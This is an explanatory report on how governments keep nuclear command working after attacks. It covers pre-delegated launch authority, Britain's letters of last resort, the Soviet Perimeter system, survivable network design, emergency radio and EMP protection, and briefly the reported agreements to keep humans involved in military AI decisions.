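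Another round of NINE LIVES was held in March 1982, alongside a war game called IVY LEAGUE. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, played the vice president. On the fourth day a simulated Soviet attack killed the president in the White House, and Helms ordered retaliation from the airborne command post. A CIA official who took part found it daunting that some 30 people were supposed to manage a world war, foreign relations and a country of 250 million. He was supporting the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, who struggled to follow the briefing on the nuclear war plan even though he had served on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress. A successor further down the line of succession could well have found the briefing harder to follow.

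Burr reports that Reagan's 1983 budget included a total of more than $14.7 billion for command and communications, compared with $11.2 billion in new spending planned under Carter for the previous year. The history Burr published ends in 1981, so it cannot show how much safer this money made the system.

### Would it have worked?

American officials were calculating the odds of such a strike succeeding by January 1961, when a Pentagon study group briefed the incoming defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to CSBA, the group concluded that 35 Soviet missiles aimed at 14 sites would have at least a 90% chance of destroying the entire political and military leadership that controlled the nuclear forces. If the results at each site were independent, the attacker would need a better than 99% chance of success at every one. The defender could therefore make the attack much less likely to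 succeed by adding a few command posts. For example, three command aircraft, each with an even chance of escaping, would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 90% to about 11%.

By the early 1980s there were independent studies as well as official ones. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at Brookings, argued in "Nuclear Decapitation" (1981) that fewer than 100 well-aimed weapons could wreck the command centres and communications of the military chain of command, and that fifty would probably be enough to prevent the United States from directing its forces coherently. His estimate is plausible given the partial list of targets that Hamre and colleagues compiled the same year: 13 warning radars, 15 posts for nuclear commanders, eight large radio transmitters and three national command centres, one of which was the president's aircraft. Aiming two warheads at each of these 39 targets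 would take 78 of the Soviet Union's thousands.

Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), defined the command system more broadly, including warning sensors, intelligence services and the procedures for putting forces on alert. He was especially concerned with how the American and Soviet systems would react to each other. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that analysts had spent decades counting the weapons that would survive an attack while neglecting whether anyone could still order their use. He also wrote a more detailed report for Congress, but outsiders cannot check it because the Pentagon classified it so highly that Blair himself could no longer read it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon*.

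All three writers feared that weak command would push leaders to fire early. Steinbruner reasoned that a side that waits may lose the ability to give any order, while a side that strikes first does so with its command intact and has a slight chance of preventing retaliation altogether. That chance might appeal to leaders who thought war was coming anyway. Bracken worried that one side's precautions, such as dispersing bombers, would put the other side on alert, which would then alarm the first. He thought central command acted more as a safety catch than as a trigger for forces that were ready to fire, so destroying it might release them. Blair wanted a command system strong enough for the United States to ride out an attack and delay its response, even by a day.

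A 1981 Joint Chiefs study, which Burr summarises, shows why delay was unattractive. If the Soviet Union attacked command and communications first, the United States would have little chance of reliably launching its forces before the main attack arrived. Even a limited strike could therefore be dangerous. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* explains that an attack that only slows a command system may look like the first step in destroying the victim's weapons, and so provoke the response it was meant to prevent.

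But a Soviet planner could never have been sure that an attack on American leaders would succeed. A single surviving aircraft or submarine could do enormous damage, and Steinbruner accepted that individual crews might still retaliate. Some American commanders held pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after its own leaders had died. Killing the enemy's leaders would also remove the people who could agree to stop fighting. In a 1980 paper, American officials doubted that Moscow would consider a decapitation attack sufficient by itself, and expected one only as part of a much larger strike. Burr raises the possibility that the Pentagon exaggerated Soviet capabilities throughout.

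These are good reasons to think that a decapitation attack would have been reckless, and they may help explain why nobody tried one. They are much weaker evidence that an American government would have stayed in command. Scattered crews who fire back on their own can deter an enemy, but they cannot negotiate a ceasefire or run a country. The argument from uncertainty is also strongest in peacetime, when the attacker can choose to do nothing. Steinbruner's attacker already believes that war is unavoidable, so it has much less to lose by taking the risk.

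### What the plans took for granted

American planners knew who the enemy was and expected several days' warning of a war. In 1980, most of the intelligence community thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need at least eight days to prepare for war in Europe, and the players in that year's NINE LIVES exercise had time to disperse selected successors before the missiles arrived. TREETOP relied on such warning, because the president had to recognise the danger and send people away before it was too late. The president might never make that decision if the attacker looked harmless until the last moment or its identity remained unclear. An unidentified attacker would also be harder to deter, since a threat to retaliate requires a known target.

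Cold War governments also expected an attack to be unmistakable. Satellites can detect the intense heat of a missile launch, and radars can then track the warheads, whereas an intruder in a computer network produces no comparable signal. American commanders required evidence from both satellites and radars because a mistake could have started a war. The share of launches that the satellites detected rose from about 60% in 1978 to 96% in 1980, according to Burr.

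Planners worried about jamming and sabotage mostly as ways to disable equipment, and they generally trusted whatever still worked. Two false alarms showed the risk of that trust. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made the warning computers display a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced similar warnings. Officers caught both errors by checking the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. That check would fail if the same fault or intruder affected both the sensors and the computers.

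The command system of the 1960s had to last only long enough to pass on an order to retaliate. Carter's directive required the presidency to survive repeated attacks, so planning no longer assumed a short war, at least on paper. Yet the planners who worked out the details asked a successor's team to last just 30 days on its own supplies, and they doubted that a fully mobile convoy relying on hidden stores of food and fuel could last long.

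## Who may act when headquarters falls silent?

If shelters, command aircraft and dispersed successors all fail, the officers who still control weapons must either wait for an order that may never come or act without one.

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear forces must always be able to carry out a valid order, even after a devastating attack, and must never fire by accident or without authority. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that steps toward one requirement can undermine the other. For example, a permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a thief from using a weapon, but it also prevents a loyal crew from using it if everyone who holds the code is dead.

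The obvious protection against decapitation is to let more people order retaliation. Suppose only one person has that authority, and an attack has a 50% chance of killing or isolating that person. If six others have the same authority and face the same odds independently, the chance that nobody can give the order drops below 1%. But each of the seven might also give it wrongly, through panic or bad information. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given crisis, the chance of a wrongful order rises from 0.1% to 0.7%.

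Spreading authority is a poor trade in a crisis where the chance of attack is only one in 1,000. It lowers the chance of being attacked and unable to reply by about 0.05 percentage points but raises the chance of a wrongful order by 0.6 points. The case for it therefore rests mostly on deterring the attack. Very tight control is also hazardous because, as Feaver notes, subordinates who find the rules unworkable tend to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

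### Eisenhower's advance permission

President Eisenhower accepted the risk of authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s he approved instructions for using these weapons in the air defence of the United States, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation. Detailed instructions followed for a few senior commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Officials kept revising these instructions until May 1960, and Burr (2001) published them in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

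A commander could use nuclear weapons only after an attack of a listed kind, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad, and only when there was no time or no way to reach higher authority. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which gives the conditions for Strategic Air Command, refers to a nuclear attack that officers had authenticated by procedures the president had approved, at a time when they could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

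The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a lawful successor. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarises a February 1957 draft that also limited commanders to the necessary size and number of weapons and the necessary military targets, and told them to report any use to the president at once. But the final instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. Burr points out that the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet-bloc troops were overrunning his own.

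Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself because he feared that someone might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and insisted that only six or seven top commanders read the instructions. Each commander had to certify that nobody else had seen the instructions. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that allied governments would find out and try to restrict American weapons or even expel American forces. Secrecy avoided that dispute but weakened deterrence, since Soviet planners could only guess that killing the president would not prevent retaliation.

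Later presidents kept the arrangement. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a nuclear war. But the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that commanders still held advance authority in the early 1960s. President Johnson renewed that authority in 1964. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, the plan by then called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson changed the plan to allow a limited response, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

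In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that versions of pre-delegation lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumably remained in effect. He wanted the president to revoke them. The American government has not said publicly whether any are still in effect.

### Letters in a submarine's safe

Britain keeps one submarine armed with nuclear missiles at sea at all times. Only the prime minister can order a launch, although in a crisis he or she may name deputies to make the decision if the prime minister dies. If the deputies die too, the submarine's captain has a sealed letter from the prime minister. Gower (2019), who commanded two submarines and later worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that each new prime minister writes a letter for every captain after a briefing on the options. The submarine carries everything it needs to launch,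 because a lock that required a code from London would prevent a launch if nobody there could send it.

The captain has to establish that Britain has been destroyed but cannot ask anyone, since a transmission could reveal the submarine's position. A Cabinet Office brief from June 1983 set out the procedure for the Polaris submarines. The captain was to open a letter from the commander of the fleet if there had plainly been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval transmissions from Britain had stopped for four hours. That letter gave the conditions for opening a second letter, from the prime minister.

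In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), the historian Peter Hennessy described the best-known test, writing that one of the last checks, made over several days, was whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme had gone off the air. Gower does not list the current checks, but says they involve many steps and take a long time. The submarine can wait because it is very hard to find.

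A retired planner told Hennessy that the letter can contain one of four instructions: join the Americans, if they are still there; go to Australia, if it is still there; retaliate; or use your own judgement. Other accounts include an order not to retaliate. The government has not confirmed any of these lists. When a journalist asked for documents about the options in July 2026, the Ministry of Defence replied that it held none and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). Nobody can check old letters, because officials do not keep them.

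Three of Hennessy's four options are orders written in advance. The fourth is pre-delegation, and it leaves the choice to a captain who knows little about who attacked or why. The difference may be smaller in practice, because James Acton, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk post, had heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate.

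The prime minister might not want to retaliate. The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008) describes a BBC interview in which Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, indicated that he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. Gower argues that the letters deter regardless of their contents, because an enemy cannot rule out an order to retaliate. This deterrent works better if the arrangement is public, and Britain officially disclosed the letters in 2008.

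The prime minister who wrote the letter may also have left office. Naval Gazing (2026) recounts that a submarine that sailed shortly before Tony Blair became prime minister in 1997 was carrying John Major's letter, which nobody could replace until the submarine returned. If an attack had destroyed Britain before then, the captain would have followed instructions from Major, who had just lost the election.

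### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The Soviets were testing Perimeter, their retaliation system, whose command rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter that the first missile had relayed a launch order to the second.

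In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Pavel Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives the fullest recent account of how a Soviet reserve command post was supposed to order a launch once the country's leaders were gone. Three conditions had to be met. First, the national leadership had to send a preliminary command, which unblocked the launch system but did not order a launch. The reserve command post then had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Finally, it had to establish that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone. The designers of the wider Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

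The main accounts largely agree on these conditions but differ on the role of the people at the reserve post. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. A New York Times story carried by the Roanoke Times (1993) reports that some American intelligence analysts at the time thought such a system unlikely but possible.

According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on missile command, the crew had a real decision to make. Nicholas Thompson interviewed him for Wired, and Thompson's *Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) reports that authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, perhaps a minister or a junior officer. The system shuts down if the line to the General Staff still works and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*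 (2009) adds that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership chose one with duty officers. Yarynich was also one of Hoffman's sources, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Documents that Podvig cites support them on the main point. Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, and also discussed warning the enemy when they switched it on, but the automatic mode lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way. Podvig still considers it unknown whether the crew was free to refuse. The system probably included a human step, but an officer trained to follow a checklist might have treated it as a formality.

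The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. Ron Rosenbaum, writing in Slate in 2007, recalled the complaint in the film *Dr Strangelove* that a secret doomsday machine cannot deter anyone. Yarynich answered that Perimeter restrained the Soviet leaders. A leader who trusted the system to retaliate could wait to see whether a warning was real, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance.

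### What silence is evidence for

All three arrangements treat lost contact as a sign that the capital may be gone. That sign is weaker the more often contact fails for other reasons.

Suppose that on a tense day, a commander at a remote post thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that an enemy will destroy the capital. Its destruction would cut every channel, while ordinary faults cut any given channel on one day in 100. Over a million such days, a commander with only one channel would lose contact on about 10,000 days because of a fault and on about 100 because the capital had been destroyed. So when the channel goes dead, there is only about a 1% chance that the capital has been destroyed.

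Silence is much stronger evidence of destruction when there are more independent channels. With two, faults would silence both on only 100 of the million days, so if both were silent, the chance of destruction would be 50%. If there were three and all were silent, it would be 99%.

An attacker might also silence every channel at once without touching the capital, perhaps by breaking into a network they all share. If this happens on one day in 1,000, it causes silence on 1,000 of the million days, ten times as many as real destruction does. The last row of the table adds sensors that report nuclear explosions and give a false report one time in 1,000, independently of everything else.

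| What the commander observes | Chance the capital is gone, if only faults can cause false silence | The same, if an attacker can also cause it |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, dead | 1% | 0.9% |
| Two channels, both dead | 50% | 8% |
| Three channels, all dead | 99% | 9% |
| Three dead, and sensors report an explosion | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A fourth or fifth channel would hardly change the 9%, because the same attack would silence those too. If the attack became so easy that somebody tried it on one day in 100, the figure would fall to about 1%, no better than with a single channel. A different kind of evidence helps much more, which is a good reason to require signs of explosions, as both Perimeter and Eisenhower's instructions for Strategic Air Command did. But an attacker who could also corrupt the sensors would bring the figure back down to 9%.

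If an attacker can easily silence headquarters, commanders can fail on either side of Feaver's dilemma. A commander with orders to retaliate after losing contact could start a war because communications were jammed. RAND, an American research institute, lists a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand system as one of three routes to an accidental war between the United States and Russia. A more careful commander would see only a 9% chance that the capital had been destroyed and would wait, even if it had been. An attacker who could also forge orders would not need either commander to make a mistake.

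Waiting can help a commander distinguish a technical fault from the destruction of headquarters. If technicians repair nine faults out of ten within a day, the chance that headquarters has been destroyed rises from 1% to 9% when a single channel is still dead after a day. An attacker can prolong the silence, but this usually takes effort and carries a growing risk of discovery. The benefit of waiting favours the British arrangement, in which a hidden submarine captain can listen for days, but a commander whose own forces are under attack may have only minutes.

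### Actions that can be undone

How sure a commander needs to be also depends on the action. If acting wrongly would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly doing nothing, the commander should act only when at least 99.9% sure. If acting wrongly would be only a twentieth as bad, about 5% is enough, so the 9% in the table would justify acting.

Many defensive steps can be undone when contact returns. For example, a local commander can disconnect a suspect network, switch to a fallback channel, move aircraft or send successors out of the capital. A government can safely let commanders take such steps on weak evidence, and probably should. Launching a ballistic missile is at the other extreme, since nobody can redirect or destroy a British Trident missile once it has left the submarine, as Gower explains.

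Eisenhower-era instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to alert crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A recall needs a working radio. Strategic Air Command solved this problem in the late 1950s with a rule called positive control. Bombers sent up on a warning turned back at a set point unless they received an order to continue, so they would return if communications failed. Other delegated powers could work the same way, expiring after a few hours unless somebody with authority renewed them.

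Defensive actions can be irreversible. American presidents allowed almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere, according to documents released by the National Security Archive. Yet nuclear explosions over a country's own territory can cause serious harm. Conventional air defence can also have irreversible consequences. In 1988 the captain of the American cruiser Vincennes, who had authority to defend his ship, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The same caution applies to Iran's delegated military cells, because a missile strike on a neighbouring country cannot be undone.

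Computer attacks can move too quickly for defenders to ask permission. Feaver and Kenneth Geers, in a chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, therefore conclude that defenders may need some pre-delegated authority, as nuclear commanders did. Most of what defenders would do within their own government's networks is reversible. Breaking into an attacker's computers is riskier, because the damage may spread and the attacker may have routed the operation through somebody else's machines. But disconnecting a government's own network can also cause confusion. If a headquarters cuts its links to stop an intruder, the silence may make distant commanders wonder whether it still exists. The staff should announce the cut beforehand or confirm it over a separate channel.

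Reversible steps can also provoke irreversible ones, which is why Bracken worried about dispersing bombers. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that delegating nuclear authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endangers stability. Giving commanders authority only to move forces is safer than letting them use those forces, but an opponent may not be able to tell which authority they have been given.

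### A promise to keep humans involved

Automating launch decisions would remove the officer who might hesitate. Feaver says it has been technically possible for decades to take people out of the launch sequence entirely, but that every generation of leaders has understood this would be "foolhardy in the extreme".

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on something similar for military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that humans should always take part in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second statement is narrower because it covers only large operations. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded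 the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

The two governments had been more formal two months earlier. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents among the results of Xi's visit to Washington, and reports that the two militaries planned a memorandum on crisis communication. In November 2024, the White House also stated in writing that President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

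As Bessent described it, the November understanding does not specify which human must be involved, or how. The small team in Blair's version of Perimeter would arguably satisfy it, although their work was mechanical, as would a junior officer with no lawful authority to decide. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, argues that the problem is more complex than keeping a human in the loop. An officer who approves a launch because an AI system has reported that the capital is destroyed may have no independent way to check the report, in which case requiring the officer's consent would add little protection against a false one.

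## Which communications keep working when networks are destroyed?

A commander can treat lost contact as a sign of disaster only if little else could silence the channels. RAND produced one of the earliest detailed plans for a network that could survive a heavy attack, and the plan's central idea later became part of the internet.

### Baran's distributed network

*On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compares three kinds of network. In a centralised network, every station connects to a single hub, so losing the hub disconnects them all. A decentralised network joins several hubs, and losing a few of them splits it into disconnected parts. In a distributed network, the stations form a mesh, each with links to several neighbours, and no station is much more important than any other.

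The engineer Paul Baran measured a network's survival by counting the stations that were still standing and connected to the largest surviving group. He counted smaller groups as lost, even if undamaged, because they could not act together with the rest. He then simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, varying the chance of destroying each station and the ratio of links to stations. A ratio of three gives a typical station six neighbours, because each link joins two stations.

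If an attack destroys half the stations, no network can keep more than about 50% of the original stations connected. Baran found that about three links per station were enough to come close to the limit set by the number of survivors, even under very heavy attack, and that adding more links achieved little. When every station was working, links that were down half the time did hardly any harm, so it made sense to buy many cheap links instead of a few excellent ones. The mesh held up well as the attack grew heavier, but beyond a certain point it quickly split into disconnected groups.

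To split such a network in two, an enemy would have to destroy every link between the halves. Baran calculated that if there were 32 of these links and each weapon had an even chance of destroying its target, the enemy would need 288 weapons to have a better than 90% chance of success.

These results assumed that a message could take any surviving route. Baran also simulated the more common method of the time, in which engineers chose three separate routes between each pair of stations in advance. This method did much worse after even slight damage. If each route runs through ten relay stations, and each relay has a 90% chance of surviving, a given route survives only 35% of the time. At least one of the three survives about 72% of the time, whereas a message in a mesh can usually go around the destroyed relays.

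Baran proposed routing messages around damage without a control centre by cutting them into standard blocks of about 1,024 bits, much like today's internet packets. Each block carries its destination, its origin and a counter that increases by one at every relay. If blocks from San Francisco arrive on a station's western link with low counts, San Francisco must be close in that direction. Each station keeps a table of these counts and sends traffic for San Francisco out on the link with the lowest one. If that link is busy or dead, the station immediately uses the next best instead of holding the block, which is why Baran called the method "hot-potato" routing. Recent counts replace old ones, so the table adjusts to damage and repairs. In a simulation of 49 stations that started with empty tables, traffic was flowing efficiently within half a second.

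### Why the internet is less robust

The internet also sends packets along whatever route its equipment can find, but it is less evenly connected than the mesh Baran simulated. Much of its traffic passes through a few large carriers, exchange buildings and undersea cables, and an attacker who can choose targets would start with those.

Besides a working route, people need working computers and online services to communicate. A ministry may keep its mail in one cloud company's data centres, have its staff log in through another company's servers, and install the same update on all its computers on the same night. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and some American emergency call centres, even though the internet's cables and routers were working normally.

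Data centres can also be military targets. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, told Congress that Iran had damaged American data centres in the region with drones and missiles during the 2026 war (Montgomery (2026)). He also described a cheaper way to disrupt mobile networks. In September 2025 the Secret Service dismantled a large bank of SIM cards around New York. Officials said it could have overwhelmed the city's telecommunications, including emergency services, although nobody had used it that way.

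### Channels that can outlast the network

Governments therefore keep older or more specialised channels as well. None of them is good at everything.

| Channel | Typical data rate (bits per second) | Range | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried fibre-optic cable | Billions or more | Thousands of kilometres | About 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km | Fixed route, with equipment that needs power |
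| Very low frequency (VLF) radio | 50–200 | Thousands of kilometres, and some metres under the sea | Seconds for a short order | Huge fixed transmitters, and submarines cannot reply |
| High-frequency (HF) radio | Up to about 10,000 in a voice channel | Thousands of kilometres | Under a tenth of a second once connected | Changes in the upper atmosphere, jamming and eavesdropping |
| Protected satellite | Thousands to a few million | About a third of the Earth | About a quarter of a second | Few satellites, which take years to replace |
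| Airborne relay | 50–200 by VLF, far more by direct radio | Thousands of kilometres by VLF, about 350 km to the ground by direct radio | Under a second by direct radio | Needs fuel, runways and crews |
| Courier | Very high on average | Wherever the courier can travel | Hours or days | Slow, and an enemy can follow or capture the courier |

Burying a cable protects it from blast and weather, and an enemy cannot jam it from a distance. But repairs are slow if an attacker cuts it in several places, and a long cable needs powered amplifiers.

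VLF radio uses waves 10 to 100 kilometres long, which travel around the world between the ground and the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. Changes in the ionosphere affect VLF much less than HF. Gast (2019), in *Evolution of VLF and LF Systems*, attributes VLF's low data rate to its antennas. Even a very tall mast is tiny compared with the wavelength, so it radiates poorly. Engineers compensate with 500 to 1,000 kilowatts of power and a very efficient antenna, but such an antenna works only over a narrow band of frequencies, which typically limits the signal to about 200 bits per second. At that rate, an order of 100 characters would take about four seconds to send, and a one-megabyte photograph about 11 hours. Gast, a sales manager for a maker of naval radios, thinks newer transmitters can do better.

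Navies accept the slow speed of VLF because its signals reach submarines under water. According to the Australian Space Academy, a signal falls to 37% of its surface strength at a depth of roughly 500/√(σf) metres, where f is the frequency in hertz and σ is the water's conductivity, about 4 for seawater. That depth is 1.8 metres for VLF at 20 kilohertz and 8 centimetres for HF at 10 megahertz. At ten metres, only about a third of one per cent of the VLF signal is left. *Submarine Communications* (Singh and Pal) puts the practical limit for VLF at 8 to 10 metres, while the Academy says 20 may be possible. Extremely low frequencies reach about 100 metres but carry data so slowly that navies have used them mainly to tell a submarine to come up for a longer message.

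HF radio, or shortwave, covers 3 to 30 megahertz. The ionosphere bends these waves back to Earth, so stations thousands of kilometres apart can communicate without cables, satellites or relays that an attacker could destroy. But a frequency that works at noon may fail at midnight, so modern radios use automatic link establishment, which tries several frequencies and picks one that gets through. Solar storms and nuclear explosions can still black out HF for hours. *Medium Frequency Communications*, a Navy training text from Integrated Publishing, lists very low frequency (VLF) radio as the backup for such blackouts.

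Protected military satellites use extremely high frequencies, which let them send narrow beams and hop rapidly across a wide band, so a jammer has to spread its power thinly or get inside the beam. Military satellites are slow to replace. In June 2026 the US Space Force ordered two satellites of a different, narrowband type under a contract worth up to $2 billion, and Boeing (2026) expects to deliver the first in 2031.

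A submarine also has to raise an antenna above the water to use a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shipboard Communications Equipment*, a copy of an American plan from the 1990s, concludes that no single frequency band could meet all of a submarine's needs, because the faster ones risked revealing its position. If the VLF stations on shore are destroyed, Navy relay aircraft can send the order using a very long trailing wire as an antenna.

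Couriers are the oldest of these channels, and Iran's leaders have relied on them while under attack. A courier who carries a one-terabyte drive for ten hours moves over 200 million bits per second on average, far more than any of the emergency radios. But nothing arrives until the journey ends, and a reply takes another ten hours.

### Protection against electromagnetic pulse

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electronics across a continent without harming anyone directly. The National Coordinating Center for Communications' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), an official American guide, divides the pulse into three parts.

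The first part, E1, is over within about a millionth of a second. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces an intense burst of radio energy. Cables pick it up like antennas and carry damaging voltages into connected equipment. E2 lasts up to a second and resembles lightning, so protection against lightning or E1 mostly covers it. E3 lasts up to several minutes and, like a severe solar storm, drives currents through long conductors such as power lines and undersea cables. The guide's upper estimate for the southern continental United States is 85 volts per kilometre, or 8,500 volts over a 100-kilometre line.

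Fibre-optic cable without metal parts does not pick up the pulse, although the equipment at each end can. The most thorough protection for equipment is a sealed metal enclosure, with filters and surge protectors on every wire that enters it. The guide sets four levels of protection according to how long an organisation can afford to be out of action:

- **Level 1, for longer outages:** unplug spare equipment, wrap it in foil, fit surge protectors rated for lightning, and store a week of fuel.
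- **Level 2, for outages of hours:** add surge protectors rated for the pulse, metal-free fibre and protected HF radio.
- **Level 3, for outages of minutes:** add shielding of at least 30 decibels and 30 days of protected power.
- **Level 4, for outages of seconds:** use military standards and at least 80 decibels of shielding, as for nuclear command or presidential conference calls.

Decibels are logarithmic, so the last two levels differ more than they appear to. A standard test pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. Shielding of 30 decibels would reduce that to about 1,600, and 80 decibels to 5. A badly sealed door or one unfiltered cable can undo much of this protection, so sites at both levels need regular checks.

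The guide estimates that Level 3 would cost far less than 1% of the system's price at many sites, and Level 4 between 1% and 5% if designers include it from the start. These estimates may be too low, because the guide was written mainly by specialists who helped write the protection standards, one of whom founded an engineering company in the field. But the levels let agencies avoid paying for protection they don't need. Defense One (2022) reported that official advice accepts restarting equipment or replacing it from spares where an interruption would do little harm.

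Engineers also have to consider which pulse is most likely. Murch (*EMP/HEMP Resilience*, 2026) ranks a nuclear pulse highest in impact but lowest in probability, and a solar storm high in impact and medium in probability. Deliberate interference from a device on the ground falls between the two in probability and would affect only a region.

The best backup for one disaster may be a poor choice for another. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, North Carolina's emergency managers wanted a stock of terminals for low-orbit satellites, which are quick to set up and don't depend on local cables. The guide tells agencies preparing for a nuclear pulse to avoid those satellites and consider ones in much higher orbits. A high-altitude nuclear explosion can fill low orbits with radiation. An American test in 1962 did this and crippled several satellites.

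### When backups fail together

Backups are much less useful when they share a cause of failure, as Baran (1962) recognised in *On Distributed Communications Networks*. If four independent channels each fail 10% of the time, all four fail together with a probability of 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 cases. A 5% chance of a common cause that disables all four raises that probability to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5%, which is 500 times as high. Because the common cause accounts for nearly all of this risk, adding a fifth channel helps substantially only if that cause would not disable it too.

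| Arrangement | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent channels, each failing 10% of the time | 0.01% |
| The same four, with a 5% common cause | 5.01% |
| A fifth channel that shares the common cause | 5.00% |
| A fifth channel that is fully separate but fails half the time | 2.5% |
| A fifth channel that is fully separate and fails 10% of the time | 0.5% |

An unreliable radio that shares no cause of failure with the other channels therefore adds far more protection than another reliable line that shares one. Spending money to prevent the common cause is also effective, since cutting its probability from 5% to 1% would reduce the chance of total failure to about 1%.

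The 5% is an example, and probably a high one for ordinary faults. Safety engineers often assume that between 1% and 10% of a component's failures will also disable its backups. At the upper figure, all four channels would fail together about 1% of the time, which is still 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. An attacker, however, would look for causes of failure that the channels share.

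Power loss is the most obvious shared cause of failure. Quebec's grid operators, like those elsewhere, planned to withstand the loss of any one major component. A solar storm in March 1989 knocked out seven in 57 seconds, and the whole province lost power 35 seconds later. Generators help only while fuel lasts, and fuel deliveries to several sites may use the same road. Hurricane Helene damaged power lines and fibre connections together, according to CISA's *Fall 2024 SAFECOM Bi-Annual Meeting Executive Summary* (2025), the American cybersecurity agency's record of an emergency communications meeting it supports.

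Channels that have no physical link can still depend on the same software. A satellite terminal, an office telephone and a digital radio may all run the same operating system or accept updates from the same server. Two suppliers may also rent space in the same cable, and a customer who buys from both may not know it.

Many networks rely on an easily overlooked timing signal from GPS satellites to keep their equipment synchronised. CISA warns that jammers, which are illegal but often simple and easy to obtain, can disrupt both emergency radio and systems that rely on GPS. A site with its own accurate clock can keep good time for a while after losing the signal.

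A staffing problem can also disable several backups at once, if only a few people know how to use them or if the staff depend on the network they are supposed to repair. When the Canadian carrier Rogers lost its entire network in July 2022, cutting off more than 12 million customers, many of its own engineers also lost phone and internet service. The company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors.

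A channel that can survive an attack may still depend on ordinary infrastructure at either end. For example, headquarters has to get its message to a very low frequency (VLF) transmitter, usually over a line on land. A backup is fully independent only if every link between the speaker and the listener is separate from the network it backs up.

### Government radio in 2025 and 2026

HF radio shares relatively little infrastructure with the internet and the telephone system, and American agencies still maintain several HF networks. The largest military network is a joint Air Force and Navy system of 13 stations around the world. Air Combat Command's *High Frequency Global Communications System (HFGCS)* (2026) lists the president, nuclear forces and senior members of Congress among its users. The system carries orders to nuclear forces and supports more than 2,500 aircraft, ships and other military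 assets. Its operators can connect a radio call from an aircraft to a military or commercial telephone line, but those calls depend on the telephone network.

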